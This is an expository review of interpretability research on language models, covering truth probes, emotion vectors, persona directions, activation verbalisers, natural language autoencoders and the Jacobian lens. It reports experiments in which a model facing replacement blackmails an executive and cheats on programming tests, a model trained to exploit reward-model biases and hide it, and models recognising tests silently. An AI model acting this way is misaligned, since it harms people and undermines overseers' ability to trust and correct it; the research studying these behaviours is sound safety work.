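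Another difficulty is that, according to the most popular theories, what a system represents depends partly on its surroundings. A person with exactly our brain states who lived on a planet where some other clear liquid filled the oceans would be thinking about that liquid, not water. If the same is true of language models, studying activations alone cannot completely settle what the models represent. Chalmers thinks a description such as "the clear liquid around here" would usually serve just as well as "water".

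### When an internal state counts as a belief

Belief is the attitude that researchers have studied most, usually by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a state should meet before we call it a belief:

- **Accuracy:** what we read from the state should be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer.
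- **Coherence:** the readings should be logically consistent, and rewording a sentence should not change them.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state should work across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write.

All four criteria are matters of degree. Accuracy proves little on its own, because the statements in a test set must be settled facts, which share other properties, such as being easy to check online. The model's internal state might track one of those properties instead of truth. To illustrate the use criterion, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which to take into the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" works as a belief, pushing that state towards falsehood might make the model recommend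 the newspaper.

In earlier work, they had tested an accurate probe whose training data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the probe had trained on some other negated sentences. Statements about cities show how this can happen:

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
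|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

In the first two rows the answers agree, so a probe trained on such statements could learn either property. If it learns whether the city and country belong together, it will misclassify every negated statement.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on other plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10, it ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked on both plain and negated statements.

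Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" with a general one that tracks truth with or without the "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and in later layers the general direction explained more. An earlier study had looked only at layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies two dimensions, but that layer now seems to fall partway through a shift from the reversing direction to the general one.

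Even the later direction is not a general marker of truth. True and false statements separate only in later layers for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. For these kinds of statements, probes also generalize less well as the number of steps needed to evaluate them increases. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changes the direction.

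A direction is not a plausible candidate for a belief if it depends heavily on how questions are worded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examined an "honesty" direction in five models. With the original wording, it separated the two classes with a score of at least 0.9997. On paraphrased questions, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, even when the paraphrase only replaced some words.

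These failures may come from the model rather than the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe, though it sets a low standard by counting anything better than chance as success. Chalmers would say that a model whose answers change with the wording has no stable belief, much as people sometimes half-believe things. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the internal representations of truth were no more robust when the model usually answered correctly. In those cases, either the model relies on something the probes missed, or the standard questions are too familiar to show how fragile its knowledge is.

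Whether a network uses the information it represents is the hardest condition to check. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. Probes could read the truth of negated statements about geography almost perfectly, yet two of the models often judged such statements wrongly. Fine-tuning on examples corrected their answers, while the probes did as well as before. The information had been available, but the base models weren't using it properly. A probe trained only on plain statements got the negated ones backwards in both models, which suggests that their answers had followed whether the city and country belong together. The study did not check this for individual statements.

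By Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, Llama's middle layers contain a good candidate for beliefs about which country a city is in. There is much weaker evidence for a single state that marks truth on every subject.

### Emotion concepts

Researchers have better evidence that networks use their representations of emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) summarises a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and extracted the pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

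These vectors respond to more than emotional language. In one test, the user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, and only the dose varied between prompts. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also predicted which of 64 activities the model preferred. Adding the vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read an option made the model more likely to choose that option.

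In one set of experiments, the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" or weakening "nervous" raised that rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. A moderate amount of "anger" led to more blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Anthropic reports that the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

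The same vectors affected cheating on programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly. Without steering, the "desperate" vector grew more active with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would fool the tests, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Weakening "calm" filled the model's written reasoning with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much as weakening "calm" did, but the written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, with nothing to warn a reader of the cheating.

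Anthropic calls these states functional emotions because they influence behaviour, but it does not conclude that the model feels anything. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), which builds on the study, defines an emotion vector as a direction estimated by contrasting text about one emotion with neutral text and text about other emotions, and counts it as functional if steering with it changes behaviour. This test is easy to pass, since a fear vector that only made a model write shorter sentences would count as functional. Anthropic's results are more convincing than the test requires, because the changes in behaviour were mostly ones we would expect from the emotion's name.

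The vectors also differ from human emotions in that they mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, rather than a lasting mood. While Claude writes a story, they track the character's feelings, and they may return to Claude's own reactions when the story ends. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became active when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, by Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, therefore describes the vectors as representations of emotion concepts and calls it debatable whether they can teach us anything about emotion in brains.

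### Character as a direction

Chen and colleagues (2025) studied persona vectors, which are directions that control character traits. They found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moves a model along these directions, often unexpectedly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work.

Lu and colleagues instructed three open models to play 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and swarm. For each role, they collected 1,200 answers to questions such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. They kept the answers that fitted the role and averaged their activations into one vector per role. In all three models, the direction in which these vectors varied most ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The model's ordinary behaviour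 lay almost at the consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for ordinary behaviour minus the average for the roles.

Steering shows that this direction affects how a model presents itself. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally named its developer. When steered away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. The axis also seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered base models along it, they completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with religious purposes.

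Lu and colleagues had one model play a user in conversation with another. Discussions of coding kept the second model near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about its own nature moved it away. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis. Position on the axis predicts behaviour moderately well. When models answered a question in a role and then received a harmful request, they complied more often the farther their first answer lay from the assistant end, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. Some of the rest depends on the role. A model playing a demon complies more often than one playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant end.

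For control, Lu and colleagues set a minimum score $\tau$ along the axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the activation's score along the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the score is 2, the formula adds 3 units of $v$. If the score is 7, it changes nothing. The researchers tested this on prompts that tell a model to adopt a character willing to help with something harmful, which normally succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. Enforcing the minimum in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

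### Real patterns or borrowed words

Dennett's intentional stance offers the best defence of this vocabulary. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, a person playing against a chess computer can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, which is far easier than calculating them from the program. If such predictions are reliable, Dennett counts the beliefs and goals as real patterns in the system's behaviour.

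The experiments provide more evidence than defenders of psychological descriptions require, because researchers also found internal states that correspond to the psychological words. The "desperate" vector came from short stories but also affected blackmail and cheating at programming, so the description is useful far beyond the setting where researchers found it. Chalmers adds that an account in terms of activations might predict the same action without explaining why the model took it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that biologists explain things at the level of cells, organs and ecosystems without treating any one level as the true one. By that standard, a psychological description needs only to support prediction and intervention.

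Predicting the next word does not rule out having beliefs, though sceptics sometimes argue that a language model cannot believe anything because prediction is all it does. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we came to track the truth because doing so helped us reproduce.

A better objection is that the researchers chose the words before examining the model. Starting with 171 emotion words produces 171 vectors, whether or not the model divides things up that way. Each word also brings expectations from human life. We expect a desperate person to stay desperate when the conversation changes topic, but the emotion vectors mostly follow the text at hand. We also expect character to be stable, although a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends heavily on the last message it received. With truth probes, taking the human word at face value led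 to predictions that were exactly backwards. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. The same question applies to the "desperate" vector, which might represent desperation or just the sort of passage in which people break rules.

Both sides expect steering with "desperate" to increase blackmail, so finding that increase can't settle the question. They disagree about how the vector should interact with what the model believes and wants. People who are desperate to avoid something are more likely to do what they think will prevent it. A researcher could therefore run three versions of the blackmail scenario, each with and without steering. In the first, blackmail would stop the model from being replaced. In the second, the emails make clear that nothing can change the decision. In the third, a harmless appeal to the board would work as well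 as blackmail.

If "desperate" is the right word, steering should increase blackmail mainly in the first version and appeals to the board in the last. If the vector instead promotes the misconduct typical of desperate characters, blackmail should increase by about the same amount in all three. The researcher should write down both sets of predictions beforehand and include random vectors of the same length as a control. Anthropic's result with "anger" is a limited test of this kind, since a vector that merely encouraged blackmail would not have made the model give up its leverage. But that result was interpreted as human anger after the fact, and a furious threat could have been explained as anger just as easily.

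## Models trained to describe activations in plain language

Researchers chose the 171 emotion words and the 275 roles themselves. They would not have to if a language model could take an activation as input and describe it in its own words. Such a model is called a verbaliser, and the model whose activations it describes is called the target. The verbaliser usually starts as a copy of the target, because a copy already works with the same kind of activations. It can express a whole proposition, such as "the user's first language is Russian", where a sparse autoencoder would list features for "user" and "Russian". But a language model can write a fluent sentence about anything, so we need a way to check that the sentence describes the activation.

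### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, needs no training when the verbaliser and the target are the same model. A researcher patches the activation at one token into a run on a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model continue. LatentQA, from the same year, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. The training data come from conversations in which the assistant is instructed, for example, to talk like a pirate. The verbaliser receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the correct answer is taken from the instruction.

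Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider mixture of about a million examples. They combined LatentQA's questions with yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and a task that needs no labels, which is to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from. To insert an activation $v$, they add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token, rescaled to the same length:

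$$h' = h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracles were then tested on information that was not in the prompt. One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind.

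Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle was barely better than chance at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B (it scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance), and that it made up numbers when asked for the model's answer to an arithmetic problem. Training on questions, like training a probe, also requires known answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter most in an audit, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested.

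### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by checking each description against the activation itself. A verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. A second model, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

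$$L=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

Both models start as copies of the target, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. The activation enters the verbaliser in place of a token's vector, inside a fixed prompt that asks for four or five short passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length one. If the reconstruction also has length one, the error depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors, as in the reward given in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026):

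$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2=2(1-\cos\theta)$$

The reconstructor learns by regression, since the correct output is known. The verbaliser has no correct text to imitate, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation. The reward for each description is its negative reconstruction error, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

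When both models started as plain copies of the target, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received a mid-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus the text up to the point where each activation came from and asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking there. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then kept the verbaliser close to its initial way of writing.

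They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gave an error of 0.5 and reconstructing from the descriptions gave 0.15, the score would be 0.7. Training on the summaries typically gives a score between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

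Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. They scored the descriptions on five tasks with known answers. In one, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a mark appears beside either every correct answer or only wrong ones, and the description should reveal which. Scores generally rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus autoencoder, for example, went from 83% to 86% on classification questions. It recovered less of the variance than the two Haiku autoencoders but did best on four of the five tasks. A language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests can measure progress in training but not whether the descriptions reveal anything that the text doesn't.

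### One description, claim by claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the activation at the line break. Opus then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of the activation runs to five short passages, and we can check many of its claims:

| Claim in the description | Verdict |
|---|---|
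| The text is playful verse involving a carrot | True, although the description also calls it a limerick |
| The verse will probably end with "rabbit" | Supported by Opus's own ending and by steering |
| The last word before the line break is "rabbit" | False: the line ends with "grab it" |
| The text has the header "Foolish poetry!" | Invented |
| The text includes "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" | Invented |

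The second claim is the interesting one, because the word "rabbit" appears nowhere in the prompt. To test it, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Opus's activation at the line break:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},\qquad \Delta=R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z)$$

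When the steering was strong enough, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This is fair evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, but weaker evidence of a plan, because a vector built from a text that mentions mice often might make "mouse" more likely in almost any context.

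The third claim is false about the text, but it may not be baseless, because it includes the word Opus was about to write, though in the wrong place. A reader who discarded every sentence containing an error would have lost the most useful information in the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which are more often true.

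### What the descriptions found in audits

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it behaves dangerously in staged situations, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Opus 4.6 represented being tested without mentioning it. They generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate in ordinary conversations on claude.ai was under 1%.

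These rates depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, checking 50 descriptions per response would flag about 5% of responses. The method also misses cases. In a blackmail scenario, Opus openly mentioned a test in more responses than the method flagged.

Comparisons are more informative. When the researchers rewrote prompts to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations. Steering Opus towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that this state might represent artificial wording or benchmark format rather than a belief about being tested, and that such a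 state would respond to the same changes.

Another experiment tested whether AI agents could work out why a model behaved as it did, when researchers already knew the cause. The researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data found the cause 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

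The autoencoder had trained only on ordinary text, yet its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. However, it started as a copy of the altered model, which had already been trained on the documents. Starting from a copy is a reasonable way to audit a model, but the descriptions may have drawn on information in the verbaliser's weights as well as on the activations. The choice of layer also mattered. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

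### Reading or guessing

A verbaliser that recovers the words "United States" from an activation can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge, whether or not the target model had computed it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that earlier tests could not distinguish information read from the activation from the verbaliser's own knowledge. On questions about topics such as currencies and athletes, a LatentQA verbaliser for Llama 3.1 8B got 64% right from activations, and Patchscopes got 38%. Llama also got 64% when given only the text and the question.

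Li and colleagues then invented people and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. When each person's country suited their name, the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the countries, its accuracy fell to 3%. They also taught the facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A verbaliser that only read activations should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the kind of fact. This is strong evidence that its answers came from its own training.

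Verbalisers with broader training do better. In Karvonen and colleagues' own version of the shuffled test, their oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and their oracle for Haiku 3.5 got 35%. None of the oracles had access to the biographies, so at least some of the right answers probably came from the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* also found that an oracle predicted the tokens around an activation better than a language model given only the corresponding text. But the same post reports that the oracle answered questions on censored topics more readily when given no activations.

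A natural language autoencoder has less to guess from because it isn't given a question that hints at the answer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a more direct test. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, using either the document or only descriptions of its own activations on that document. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question. The descriptions therefore contain information that Qwen has but does not report when asked.

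This is the best evidence so far that a verbaliser recovers more from an activation than the input text, but it isn't conclusive. The verbaliser had extra training, which may have taught it to judge age or period from words it recovers from the activation. The test also suits only fairly weak models, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone than Qwen was with the descriptions.

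### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

The loss rewards a description for identifying the activation, even if the description is false. Suppose a verbaliser always described recipes as "a text about dogs" and texts about dogs as "a recipe". The reconstructor would learn the swap, and the two models would get a perfect score with descriptions that were always false.

Something close to this can happen in practice. For *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had been told to fill with falsehoods. Another model then judged which claims were true of the text:

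| Starting summaries | Variance explained at the end | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction but left almost every claim in the second autoencoder's summaries false. It also made the normal autoencoder's summaries less accurate. One likely reason the reconstruction scores were so close is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns that token, reached 0.67, so most of the score can come from a small part of the summary.

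These were small autoencoders with little training data. The one for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. The text supports 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. But its score of 0.61 is lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder, so the score can't be used to compare accuracy across models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some evidence that true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, the error usually rose more if the claim was true than if it was false. Deleting a false claim related to the text also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that we should expect these results if claims help by being close to the text, and true claims help only because they tend to be closest. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training,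 but it should have fallen if training penalised them.

Directly rewarding true claims helps to some extent. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which a second model checked each description and rewarded true claims, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, since a vague claim is hard to get wrong. More importantly, the checker can compare claims only with the text and its likely continuations. It is instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, which an auditor most wants to verify.

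In a second kind of steering experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations and steered the model with the vector difference between the two versions, odd answers became more common. The edit named no number, so it did more than promote a particular word. Šekrst and Geld argue that the vector may act like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised, in which case the result would show that the state affects the choice but not that it is a belief. Opus's original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

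### A private code

The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable by people. In early runs without the initial summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The summaries and the penalty on drifting from them keep the descriptions in English.

Readable prose could also contain a code, for instance in the order of the passages or the choice between synonyms. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Each change lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the gap did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but it does not rule out one that depends on false content. If "a text about dogs" were code for a recipe, for example, it would still stand for the recipe after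 translation into French.

A simpler shortcut is to quote the text. Bazzani and Mossing built a variant that reads activations from twelve consecutive tokens, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text. A reconstructor that received only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the variant. Much of a high score can therefore come from information that anyone could get from the transcript.

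### Contents without steps

Even a true description covers only one layer at one token. Like a probe, it cannot show whether later layers use the information. If a verbaliser described the activation at the last token of "Colosseum" as "a landmark in Rome", we still could not tell whether the model retrieves the city early, because the verbaliser could have added "Rome" from its own knowledge.

Tests of cause and effect have given poor results so far. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they tried to tell from the description of its activations whether the mark had caused the error. Performance improved early in training but did not improve further with more training or better designs. They cite a study in which several methods based on activations, including natural language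 autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how a change to the prompt would affect a model's behaviour. jaisood reached a similar conclusion in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one example, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph confirmed this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were already active on the problem itself and outweighed the tool's result. In another example, early versions of Opus answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions that kept mentioning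 Russian speakers led the team to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not.

Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check a claim about arithmetic with an attribution graph, but they know the right answer about a hidden goal only in models where they planted the goal themselves.

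## What a model can put into words, and concepts that have no word

A verbaliser can make things up because it is a second language model, trained to write fluent sentences. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, leaves much less room for invention. Researchers compute one matrix for each layer, and multiplying an activation by that matrix gives a ranking of the tokens in the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other Claude models. Gurnee also led the earlier study of how Haiku counts characters, and the character count comes up again here.

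### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The older logit lens, which Lincroft and colleagues used on the Eiffel Tower vector, applies the unembedding to an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer. This works well in late layers, where few updates remain. In earlier layers, the model may represent a spider along one direction and only later convert it into the direction that makes it output "spider", in which case the logit lens gives the wrong words.

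The J-lens estimates this conversion. If we change an activation slightly, the change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the last-layer activations at the same position and at later ones. For small changes the effect is proportional to the cause, and the matrix of proportions is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and a thousand samples of text:

$$J_\ell=\operatorname{mean}_{\,i\le j}\;\frac{\partial\, h_L(j)}{\partial\, h_\ell(i)},\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

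Here $i$ is the position of the change, $j$ is the same position or a later one, $L$ is the last layer, $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the usual rescaling. The mean runs over all such pairs of positions in all the samples. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the unembedding scored "spider" by the first entry and "web" by the second. For the activation (0.2, 0.9), the logit lens ranks "web" first. If later layers on average swap the two entries, $J_\ell$ turns the activation into (0.9, 0.2), and the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

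The average removes effects specific to one prompt. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the representation of a spider may mainly make "8" more likely. Across a thousand unrelated texts, such effects mostly cancel, leaving the tendency to say "spider" at some point.

Later positions matter because a model often retrieves a concept well before it has to produce the word. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), a commentary Anthropic invited, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves basketball at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is an unlikely next word there. Versions of the J-lens that consider only the next token do only slightly better than the logit lens.

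### The J-space

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be written as a sum of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with non-negative coefficients. The J-lens vectors work like the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, except that the vocabulary fixes the entries in advance and each already has a word attached.

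$k$ is usually 25 or less. In the middle layers, about 25 vectors improve the reconstruction of a typical activation more than random directions would, but the J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The dictionary features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping.

The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they turn into predictions of the next token. In between, they often name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, Sonnet was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting. As it copied, the J-lens listed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

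### Swapping one word for another

A readout of this kind, like any probe, shows only what an activation contains. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens listed "Soccer" just before the answer. They exchanged that word for "Rugby" as follows:

$$V=[\,v_{\text{soccer}}\;\;v_{\text{rugby}}\,],\qquad c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

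The two numbers in $c$ measure how much of each vector the activation contains, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The part of the activation orthogonal to both vectors is unchanged. After the swap, Sonnet answered "Rugby".

Perhaps any direction that encodes the sport would have worked as well. To test this, the researchers computed a vector for each concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations and subtracting a baseline. They then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. They did this for naming tasks and for questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as the spider in the question about legs.

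| What they swapped | Naming: new word among the five likeliest | Reasoning: answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Only the J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Only the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

In the naming task, the J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector. The researchers rescaled the changes to equal size, so the gap between 59% and 5% does not come from a larger change to one part. But some gap was to be expected, because they defined J-lens vectors by their effect on the model's output.

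The reasoning results are more informative because the model never says the intermediate word. When the researchers replaced the intermediate word "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from "8" to "6". The remainder had a larger effect here than in the naming task, so reasoning depends less exclusively on the J-space than reporting does. Still, most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-space.

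The vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would insert a new answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of intermediate steps with swaps of answers in Claude and found that the former took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is expected if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has. Nanda's team reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but on some of the prompts Nanda examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step. The explanation that the swap inserts the answer is therefore weaker for Claude than for Qwen.

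A rhyme gives better evidence of planning than the "rabbit" experiment did. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet would normally write "Prepared to face the coming fight". The J-lens listed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" suggests planning, because a vector that only promoted the word "light" would not be expected to change the word before it.

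Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates the flexibility of these representations by swapping "France" for "China". This one swap changed the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best on countries and worst on number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them does not line up with the vectors for the corresponding tokens.

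### What the model does without the J-space

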